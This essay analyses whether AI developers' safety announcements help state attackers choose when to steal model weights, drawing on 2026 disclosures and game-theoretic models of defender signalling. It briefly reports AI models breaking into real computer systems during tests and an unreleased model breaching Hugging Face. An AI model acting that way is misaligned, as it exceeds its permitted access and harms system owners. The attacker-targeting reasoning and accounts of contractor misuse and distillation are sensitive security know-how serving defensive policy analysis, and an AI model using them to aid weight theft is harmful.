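The formula shows when a decision changes, but not how much harm results. The harm from an announcement is the increase in expected harm from theft caused by what attackers learn from it. This is smaller than the full harm of losing a decisive model, because the theft may fail, the state may pick the wrong model, and a state that waits may still steal something later.

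The example gives a rough size for the difference if the harm to everyone else is proportional to the state's gain. Here s is again 0.5, and the decisive model is worth 100 points. A state that starts at 0.30 and learns nothing keeps its access, which is worth 25 points. If the company follows its practice of announcing, the state attacks in 48 cases out of 100 and gets the decisive model in 13.5 of them on average. It keeps its access in the other 52. Its average gain is 26.5 points, only 1.5 more than if it learns nothing.

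For the state that starts at 0.60, the average rises from 30 points to 35.5. The practice is worth more to this state, even though it would have attacked without an announcement, because holding off when no announcement comes sometimes keeps it from wasting its access. The benefit is greatest, at 7.5 points, for a state that starts at 0.5.

These figures are based on a fixed value of 25 points for keeping the access. A state that expected equally informative announcements about later models would have a better chance of choosing well if it waited. Keeping the access would then be worth more than 25 points, and the state would need stronger evidence before using it.

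## Whether safety thresholds identify the model a state would want

In the worked example, the company was three times as likely to announce stronger protection for the decisive model as for any other. For a real company, that ratio depends on what its thresholds measure. If a threshold measures an ability the state already has, or one that nearly every new model has, the state learns little from hearing that a model crossed it.

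### Help with weapons

The weapons threshold behind ASL-3 concerned models that could help people with only basic technical training. A major power has its own weapons scientists and gains little from such help. This is partly why Anthropic's security standard did not require protection against determined state attackers.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in July 2026, also has a higher weapons threshold. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best universities. A government with a modest weapons programme fits that description and might want such a model badly. A government that already employs several of the specialists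 would want it much less, so how much an announcement matters to a state could depend heavily on the expertise it already has.

### Dangerous ability and general ability

A state can learn something from a weapons threshold even if it doesn't need help with weapons. Models that are better at dangerous tasks tend to be better at most other things too, so the first model across a threshold is often the company's best, as Opus 4 was. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a clearer case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as both the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and its first to reach "Critical", the top danger rating, in cybersecurity. A thief who chose by cyber danger alone would therefore have taken OpenAI's best general model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath,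 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

Two cases don't establish how strong the correlation is, and the details suggest it is weaker than it first appears. Opus 4 only tied with Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's weapons questions. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the safety documentation for OpenAI's November models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that scores on one set of biological tests had fallen slightly, although OpenAI called the same models its most capable yet for cybersecurity.

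The bigger problem for a thief is that later models usually cross the same threshold. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's only Critical-rated model in September. Less than eleven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical in cybersecurity, so the rating no longer distinguished GPT-6 Astra from the models that followed it.

Suppose a company will build ten flagship models and the eighth will be decisive. A state knows that one of the ten will be decisive but not which. If every model from the second onwards crosses the threshold, nine carry the label, and each has a one in nine chance of being decisive. That is barely better than the one in ten chance without the label, and the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. If only the eighth and later models cross the threshold, three carry the label, each has a one in three chance, and the likelihood ratio is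 4.5.

A threshold that models cross early helps a state attacker rule out old models, which it probably didn't want anyway. To choose between the current model and a future one, the attacker needs a threshold close to the ability that would make a model decisive.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI rates models as "High" or "Critical" in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, explains that a High rating in biology or cybersecurity triggers security controls as well as protections against misuse. OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical rating would trigger.

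On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an unreleased model, Astra. It was introducing stricter controls for its more capable models, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

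OpenAI's announcement gave a state attacker more information than Anthropic's had in May 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on the day it released Opus 4, whereas OpenAI named Astra 27 days before release and was still improving security during that time. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they could be moved to more secure systems. A state that already had a way into OpenAI's systems could learn that an unusually capable model existed and that it would be harder to reach in a few weeks.

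States also want the abilities that make a model Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Intelligence agencies pay people to do this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trials in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also found a route from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. During a test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it discovered and used two more that nobody had reported.

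Customers can't use all of Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to bypass its cyber safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and would not need OpenAI's approval. The difference between buying access to a model and stealing it is therefore unusually large for a Critical cyber model.

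A strong cyber model could also weaken the case for waiting. A state that stole one might use it to find new flaws in the developer's systems and replace the access it had used up. Access would then be less scarce than the first premise assumes, and the state might do better to steal this model early than to wait for the decisive generation. The announcement would still do harm, but by speeding up the first of several thefts.

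OpenAI's categories may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September. But it used High and Critical again for the GPT-6.2 models in November, so an attacker would have been reading those ratings in late 2026.

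### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the security it recommends depends on which one a model has reached. An outsider who learned the threshold would therefore also learn how strong an attacker the company thought its security should withstand. The 2025 framework recommended lower security levels for biological and cyber threats and the highest, SL4, for the full automation of AI research, so an announcement about the automation threshold would be the most useful to a state. It would not show that the company had actually reached SL4, because the security levels are only recommendations.

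| Threshold | What the model can do | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | Significantly help people with basic training | ASL-3 |
| Anthropic: new weapons | Replace one of a few hundred leading specialists | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all research staff, or help double the pace of AI progress | Roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |
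| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems unaided | Stronger weight protection and encryption, starting in development |
| Google DeepMind: automated research | Fully automate AI research | Roughly SL4 recommended |

### Automated AI research

A state that steals a model to catch up in AI wants one that can do AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for this ability. Its wider concern is systems that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, where fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power", but for now it tests only for AI research.

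Version 3.4 of the policy gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must see or expect progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

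Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power normally grows threefold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples the pace of research on algorithms. With Anthropic's example figures, methods would then improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) in a year, and a threefold rise in computing power would bring the total to 81-fold, exactly the threshold. Agent-1 speeds up research by about half, for a total of about 16-fold. An announcement that a model had reached this threshold would therefore have identified Agent-2, the model China steals.

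A real announcement might come too late to be so useful. Anthropic can declare a crossing when it expects faster progress, but it may want to see the acceleration first, and by then the model that caused it may have a successor. The definition has also changed. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy put the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it also said it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed because of other obstacles. A state that was behind might still find those tools extremely valuable, so it would be a mistake for that state to wait for the announcement.

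### Security at the research threshold

Anthropic recommends that any AI developer whose model can automate AI research be able to argue convincingly that theft of the model would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backed the thief. It expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard on its own, because a company that paused to meet it might fall behind less careful rivals. It does promise ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal AI development.

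The 2025 policy, by contrast, tied this ability to ASL-4 security, which gave a state a reason to steal a model before that security was in place. Anthropic now uses safety levels only to describe the protections it already has, and no longer lists controls for future levels. It may never activate ASL-4. Anthropic would instead disclose a crossed threshold in a Risk Report, the regular assessment in which it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any. In the worked example, that announcement could raise p, the state's estimate that the model is decisive, without any assurance that s, its chance of stealing the model, had fallen.

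Even SL4 might not be enough, because it is not meant to withstand a leading cyber power's top-priority operations. A state could well give top priority to stealing a model that had just automated AI research, and the announcement would make that more likely.

### Whether any model has crossed

No company appears to have announced a model that can replace its research staff or has doubled the pace of AI progress. OpenAI announced a lesser step on 17 November 2026, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. OpenAI's 2025 framework set High at roughly the benefit of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. That would be useful to a state, but it is far from replacing the researchers.

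The two models had the same ratings in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and differed only in their self-improvement rating. That difference matched OpenAI's marketing. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient model for everyday work. The ratings therefore gave a state little help in choosing between them, although the state did learn that OpenAI thought Astra had reached a new level in the ability most relevant to catching up.

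OpenAI described Astra as the first model it was "deploying externally" at this level. An attentive analyst would notice that this wording leaves open whether OpenAI already had an unreleased model that met the threshold.

### The 30-day rule for internal models

Anthropic has a rule that can bring an unreleased model to public attention. It must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose risks significantly greater than those of every model it has already analysed in public. The risks must come from automated research or from what Anthropic calls high-stakes misalignment, in which an AI system with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them, on purpose or not. Weapons risks alone don't trigger the rule for an internal model.

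The 30 days run from the determination, not from the end of training, and the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. A model might therefore be in use for some time before the public hears of it. The public could also learn of a model from the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of the same kinds, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

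An analysis triggered by automated research would be a much stronger signal than the activation of ASL-3. It would concern the ability a state wants most, in a model that customers could not yet use and outsiders might not know existed. It would also stay informative for longer. Every later flagship can share an ASL-3 label, but a model triggers the 30-day rule only if its risks significantly exceed those of all the models Anthropic has analysed before, so each new analysis would point to a new leading model.

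In the worked example, the state starts at 0.20 and still waits after an announcement with a likelihood ratio of 3. If an analysis under the 30-day rule had a ratio of 9, the state's estimate would rise to 0.69, above the 0.50 it needs, and it would steal the model. The 9 is illustrative, but the ratio for ASL-3 is probably below 3, because many later models would share the label and Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 as a precaution.

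Two things could lower the ratio for an internal model. First, Anthropic might publish an analysis because a model was more likely to commit sabotage, which would give a thief reason to avoid it. The published reasoning should usually show which risk prompted the analysis, unless Anthropic redacts it. Second, the rule applies to models that "could" pose greater risks, so a cautious company might trigger it with every generation. A patient state would then learn only that the model was the best so far, and would have no reason to stop waiting for a better one.

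Under this rule, Anthropic's silence is also informative. If a state trusts Anthropic to follow the rule, a month without a new analysis suggests that the company had not recognised a major advance in an internal model by the start of that month. The state can then wait to use its access with less fear that it has already missed the decisive generation of models.

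## What announcements add to what is already public

A state that follows an AI company closely has sources besides the company's safety announcements. It can study test scores, compare prices, open an account under a false name and recruit someone who works there. If all of these already point to one model, a safety announcement about that model adds little to what the state knows.

The relevant likelihood ratio therefore compares how probable an announcement is if the model is decisive and if it is not, given everything else the state knows. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a state has read a new model's scores, tried the model, and estimated a 0.30 chance that it is decisive. The company puts nearly every model with such scores under stronger protection and announces it, with probability 0.9 if the model is decisive and 0.8 if it is not, a ratio of about 1.1. In 100 such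 situations, the company makes an announcement in 27 of the 30 decisive cases and 56 of the other 70. Only 27 of those 83 announcements concern a decisive model, so the state's estimate rises to 0.33 and it keeps waiting. In the earlier example, where the ratio was 3, the same state's estimate rose to 0.56 and it attacked.

How much an announcement adds to what is already public depends mostly on whether outsiders can use the model. Anyone could use Opus 4, a few companies could use Claude Mythos Preview, and nobody outside Anthropic could use a model the company disclosed in August 2026 as "Model 2".

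### Opus 4 and other models on sale

The ASL-3 label added almost no information for a foreign intelligence service that only wanted Anthropic's best model. Opus 4 went on sale the day Anthropic activated ASL-3 for it, so the service could have given Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 the same hundred tasks that day and seen which did better. It could also have checked the price list, on which Opus 4 cost more.

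Customers have more trouble finding out what a model can do without its safeguards. In the weapons-planning trial, Anthropic used versions of Claude that no customer could buy, so the scores it published did contain information that was not already public.

By mid-2026 this gap between the product and the weights had grown. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of the same name, explains that Anthropic offers one set of weights under two names: Mythos 5, which is available by invitation, and Fable 5, which is on general sale and has more filters. When the filters detect a hacking request, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, according to Anthropic. A spy who bought a Fable 5 account to measure its hacking ability would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. The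 spy would have to read Anthropic's test results to learn that the underlying weights score far higher at writing exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into an attack).

Still, the spy could measure Fable 5's general ability directly, and a state trying to catch up in AI needs the general ability of a company's best model. Publications about a released model matter mainly to a state that wants one of the abilities the filters block.

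### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. Staff had already been using the model for research, training and security work. The company then gave it to a small set of customers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude Mythos back and the documents that came with it drew the attention. No new safety level was involved, since Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a summary by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, counts 303 pages of these documents. Mythos could turn bugs it found in the Firefox browser into serious attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the previous model, Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from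 beginning to end, a task that would take a human expert days. And it found a flaw in a line of code that existing testing tools had checked millions of times.

For a state waiting to steal the decisive generation, a drier statement in the *Alignment Risk Update* may have been more useful. Anthropic wrote there that the difference in ability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the difference between previous releases. A state with only one chance to steal a model needs to compare generations, and Anthropic had already done so. Anthropic included the comparison because it was arguing that the good behaviour of earlier models was some evidence about the new one, and had to admit that a bigger jump in ability weakened that argument.

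Outsiders soon worked out more from the published figures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's blog post, takes the rise in a capability index that combines many tests into one score and converts it into a time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The rise corresponded to 2.86 doublings, which gives 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours, more than two working weeks. The post also highlights Anthropic's result that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each need more than 40 hours. The 87-hour figure depends on a rough conversion between two scales, and I would not rely on it. But an intelligence service's analysts can do the same calculation, and the research results are relevant to what a state that is behind in AI would want.

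The UK government's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and nobody could have got its test results without that access. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI later combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

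These tests support Anthropic's account and suggest how quickly the information would lose its value. If other developers' models kept to the trend, they would reach the same level around November 2026. A state could then choose among several models with the same skill, some of which might be easier to get.

If Anthropic had published nothing, the secret would probably not have lasted seven months. Engineers at every company in the limited release could see what the model did, and a foreign intelligence service needed to befriend only one of them. The announcement gave every state, on the same day, information that a well-connected state might have pieced together over some weeks. Those weeks matter when a lead is measured in months, especially to a state that already has a way in and is deciding whether to use it.

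### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document covering the period up to 15 July. It describes two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating training data and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no current plans to release Model 2 externally.

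Anthropic compared the models on CoBench, a test built from problems that had come up in its own research and that its staff had since solved. The model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model could fully replace its research staff | 85% |

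The lead was much smaller on Anthropic's general capability index, where Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with wide error bars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz estimated the gap at about a month of progress, but guessed that it understated Model 2's abilities because Anthropic might not have bothered to give an internal tool a full set of general skills. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes another line from the Risk Report, that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others.

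No outsider could have produced any of these numbers, because Anthropic did not sell the model and the CoBench problems come from inside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recalls that on 30 July the company had reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. One of the three models was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Readers could therefore have known two weeks earlier that Anthropic had some unreleased model, but not how it ranked or how much the staff relied on it.

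The disclosure also concerned a model that a state could get only by stealing it. A rival could wait for OpenAI's Astra to go on sale and then distil it, but no release of Model 2 was planned, so there would be no service through which to distil it. The news also came without a matching improvement in security. Anthropic had started ambitious security research projects in April, but Mowshowitz noted that the weights were still protected only at ASL-3.

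All this makes the Model 2 disclosure the most informative of the three. But it mostly gave a state waiting for a model that automates AI research a reason to keep waiting. Anthropic wrote that Model 2 was a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Its CoBench score was 22 points below the level for replacing researchers. AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

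In the terms of the worked example, such a disclosure can have a likelihood ratio below 1, so even a very informative one can make theft less likely, at least for the time being. If Anthropic were half as likely to write these things about a decisive model as about another, a state would lower its probability that the model is decisive from 0.60 to 0.43. That is below the 0.50 it needs to act, so it would hold back from a theft it would otherwise have attempted.

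If every Risk Report contained a CoBench score for the best internal model, a state could track the scores over time as they approached 85% and decide when to attempt a theft. These scores would be much more useful to the state than a safety level that many models share.

It would also be an unreliable guide. Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview found easy, so the test either is noisy or measures something other than general ability. Anthropic conceded in the same report that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' abilities. The comparisons were also a month old when they appeared, and they left out Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the 15 July cut-off.

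Readers nevertheless got a simpler message. Mowshowitz called Model 2 likely the best model in the world. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release. An official who saw only the headlines could easily have thought the model more important than the published figures support.

### The unauthorized users of Mythos Preview

The best evidence that announcements change attackers' behaviour would be an attack that followed one. The break-in to Mythos Preview looks like such a case, because the intruders got in on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the break-in two weeks later, on 21 April, citing a person familiar with the matter and documents Bloomberg had seen.

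The intruders shared a private online forum, and one of them was a contractor whose credentials gave them access, according to SiliconANGLE's April coverage. They used information leaked from Mercor, an AI startup. They had used Mythos regularly ever since, for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no sign that its own systems were affected.

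The August Risk Report probably gives Anthropic's account of the same incident, although neither account mentions the other. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. These vendors employ people to write and rate training examples. The contractors had obtained an API key, a password that lets a program use a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or reached customer data.

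According to The Next Web, the route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible through it for about two of them. If this is the incident Bloomberg reported, those two weeks probably ran from the announcement to the news story, which would mean the contractors were already using the route before anyone outside had heard of Mythos. They would have been using whatever models they could reach and tried the new one when it appeared.

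The effect of the announcement is therefore hard to isolate, because Anthropic announced the model and opened it to its first outside customers at the same time. The forum's members may have looked for Mythos because the company had called it dangerous, or they may have found it because 7 April was the first day it was available. Under either explanation, they would have gained access on the same day.

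Whichever is right, the group was not saving scarce access to steal weights later, as a state might. But the case shows that people who can get access to a famous new model will try it at once if they lose nothing by doing so.

### Distillers who switched to a new model

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* lists more than 150,000 requests by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. All three used proxy services, which disguise where requests come from, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

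Anthropic released a new model during a MiniMax distillation campaign that it had already detected. Within 24 hours, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic itself attributed the campaign to MiniMax, based on technical traces and a match with MiniMax's published product plans. It could easily measure the timing because it could see which model each request went to.

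So at least one rival was watching Anthropic's releases closely enough to respond within a day. That supports part of the fifth premise, that an attacker sees the news and acts on it. But MiniMax was responding to a product launch, which any customer could see, and it needed no safety level to know which model was newest. It also gave up nothing by switching, since it could send half its questions to the new model and the rest elsewhere, then switch back the next day. This fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which an attacker whose access survives being used should act at every opportunity. The argument about announcements concerns an attacker who would lose access by using it.

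MiniMax is also a company looking for training data. A state might back such a campaign, but Anthropic's account of the switch contains no sign of state backing.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives several reasons why the company's weights would become harder to protect, including its own success in closing other routes. Stricter checks on customers, limits on accounts that leave no records, and defences against distillation all make it harder to use Claude without safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. This is plausible, as the report says, because a state-backed company that can no longer distil Claude has a reason to ask its government for help stealing the weights, whatever Anthropic announces about safety levels.

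AI companies are best placed to test the effect of announcements, because they could count attempts to break into the systems that hold the weights and compare the weeks before and after an announcement. No company appears to have published such a count. A rise might be due to the product launch, which usually happens on the same day, so the most useful announcements to study would be those made weeks before release, like OpenAI's about Astra.

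### An intelligence service already inside

However, a state able to steal weights may also have spies who can tell it which ones to take, as China does in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview before the announcement and were using Model 2 heavily by mid-July, so a spy among them could have known about both before the public did.

The incidents of 2026 give this reply some support. Bloomberg's source said the forum group had reached several other unreleased Anthropic models besides Mythos. If hobbyists with one contractor's credentials could do that, a state could probably do better. Anthropic also admitted in the Risk Report that, until April 2026, a hostile actor could probably have got hired at one of its vendors. Around 50,000 people had access through those vendors, and for eleven months the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of their traffic.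 A state's spy in such a job could have tested the models with fewer safeguards than any customer faced.

Finding out what matters inside a company may not take long either. Before publishing the Risk Report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. It pointed out an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full and that it considered among the most informative about the models' behaviour. An intruder with the same read access could ask a model which weights to take.

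A service can read messages for years to choose which model to steal, and wait for the right moment to steal the weights, which is easier to detect. I think the reply is correct for a service in this position. It would learn little from an activation announcement, and the Model 2 disclosure would be a month-old summary of what its analysts had already read.

But an intelligence service that has a way into a company may not be able to see what the company has. It may be holding an unused flaw in the company's software, and using the flaw to look around could expose it. Or it may have access through a cloud provider or supplier that lets it reach stored data but not staff conversations. It would then depend on public information to judge what the stored data was worth. For a released model, the product itself would be enough. For Model 2, Anthropic's disclosure may have been the only sign that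 anything better than Mythos 5 existed. Even then, the service would have to find Model 2, probably under a different name, among the many exploratory versions that Anthropic trains.

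## Whether visible protection deters attackers or attracts them

When a company announces stronger protection for one of its models, attackers learn that the model is probably valuable and has become harder to steal. The announcement could therefore attract or deter them. Governments face the same problem when deciding whether to publicise how they guard cities, airports and power stations against terrorists. Economists have worked out when publicity should help, and studies of car thieves and hackers give some idea of how real attackers respond.

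### When a defender should publicise its defences

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who spreads protection over several sites and an attacker who then chooses one to attack. The attacker can strike only once, perhaps because an attack uses up its resources or exposes it. A state with only one way into an AI company is in a similar position. An earlier report of the same name (Bier, 2005) explains the model with little mathematics.

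Let v be what a site is worth to the attacker and s the chance that an attack on it succeeds. The attacker knows v for every site, sees how well the defender has protected each one, and attacks where v × s is highest. The defender can lower s by spending more on a site, but never to zero. The defender has only a rough idea of v, since a terrorist might prefer a famous landmark to a site where an attack would kill more people.

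Bier and colleagues concluded that the defender should make its choices public. An attacker who can't see the defences will try to guess them from what it knows about the defender, so the defender is no worse off doing openly what it would have done in secret. Openness also lets the defender steer the attacker away from the sites it most wants to protect. If attacking has a downside, such as retaliation or a lost chance to attack something else, publicity may even persuade the attacker not to attack at all.

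A defender who guards a minor site very heavily may push the attacker towards a more important one. The defender would then have done better to protect the minor site less, even if the extra protection had been free.

When potential targets have separate owners, each owner gains by pushing the attacker towards the others, so together they spend more on protection than they would if they shared the losses. AI companies are in this position, since a state that finds one developer too difficult may try a competitor. Bier regarded the extra spending as inefficient because some of it only moves the risk around. That objection is weaker for model weights at present. Anthropic has conceded that no leading developer can stop the most capable states, so competing to be the least attractive target would at least push all the companies to improve their security.

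### When protection gives the target away

The attacker in that model already knows what each target is worth, so it learns nothing about value from the defences. Bier warned that secrecy might be better when the attacker doesn't know. A hacker looking for company secrets may not know which computer holds them, and could find out by seeing which one the company guards most closely. The company might therefore hide its precautions, or guard worthless computers as well to mislead the hacker.

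An example with illustrative numbers shows how much an attacker's decision depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a company has two models, worth 10 and 2 points to a thief, and an attempt to steal either would succeed half the time. A thief who attacks now gives up a later opportunity worth 3.5 points. The company improves the protection of the more valuable model and has to decide whether to announce the improvement.

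A thief who knows the values expects 10 × 0.5 = 5 points from the valuable model and attacks it. If the company cuts the chance of success to 0.3 and announces this, the thief expects only 3 points and stays away. If the company makes the same cut but doesn't announce it, the thief still attacks and succeeds three times in ten.

A thief who can't tell the models apart expects an average of 6 × 0.5 = 3 points from attacking either, so the thief stays away. Suppose the company cuts the chance of success only to 0.4 and announces which model it has protected. The thief can infer that the protected model is the valuable one, expects 10 × 0.4 = 4 points from it, and attacks.

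| Does the thief already know the values? | Chance of success after the improvement | If the company says nothing | If the company announces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.3 | Attacks | Stays away |
| Yes | 0.4 | Attacks | Attacks |
| No | 0.3 | Stays away | Stays away |
| No | 0.4 | Stays away | Attacks |

In the example, a thief who hears no announcement expects no improvement in protection. Under this assumption, the announcement prevents a theft if the thief already knew the values and the new protection is strong, but causes one if the thief did not know the values and the new protection is weak.

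Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a related dilemma for a defender that knows how vulnerable its sites are when the attacker does not. Spending more on a weak site reduces the expected damage from an attack there, but may also show the attacker that the site is weak.

Powell's answer depends on how much protection an extra dollar buys. If a dollar buys no more at a weak site than at a strong one, the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need to protect the weak site. The defender should then spend the same way however weak the site is, so that its spending reveals nothing about the weakness. Game theorists call this pooling. If a dollar buys more protection at the weak site, the defender may do better to spend it there, even if that reveals the weakness to the attacker.

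A museum with one badly built gallery would face this choice. A guard at the door makes the gallery safer but shows thieves where to look. The museum should fit a cheap lock if that would solve most of the problem, but if guards can do little about thin walls, it should place them as if every gallery were well built.

Powell's reasoning about a defender hiding a weakness also applies to an AI company hiding a model's value, because a higher value and a weaker defence both raise the attacker's expected gain. It is less clear how much protection an extra dollar buys. A company's newest model is probably the hardest to lock down, since staff want to use it for many kinds of work and every restriction slows them. If so, an extra dollar would buy less protection for the model that most needs it, which favours pooling.

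In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) considered a defender who could disclose its defences truthfully, say nothing, or give false information. In the results described by Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), truthful disclosure is always at least as good as secrecy when neither side has private information, but secrecy or deception can be strictly better when the defender knows something the attacker does not. Lying about a safety level would defeat the purpose of announcing one, so an AI company's realistic choice is between telling the truth and saying less.

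Theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled a defender who sends imprecise signals to a cyber attacker. They found that the signals deter the attacker in some outcomes, while in another they lead it to attack more but still leave the defender better off. A company guarding its weights is unlikely to want more attacks unless it is confident that they will fail.

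### How well AI companies fit the models

The most important assumption in Bier and colleagues' case for openness is that the attacker knows what each target is worth. Attackers roughly know the general ability of a model on sale, so the case applies fairly well there. It hardly applies to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

The harm in the example is therefore most likely when a company reveals a valuable unreleased model whose security would not stop a state attacker. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 might have been such a case if the model had been close to automating AI research.

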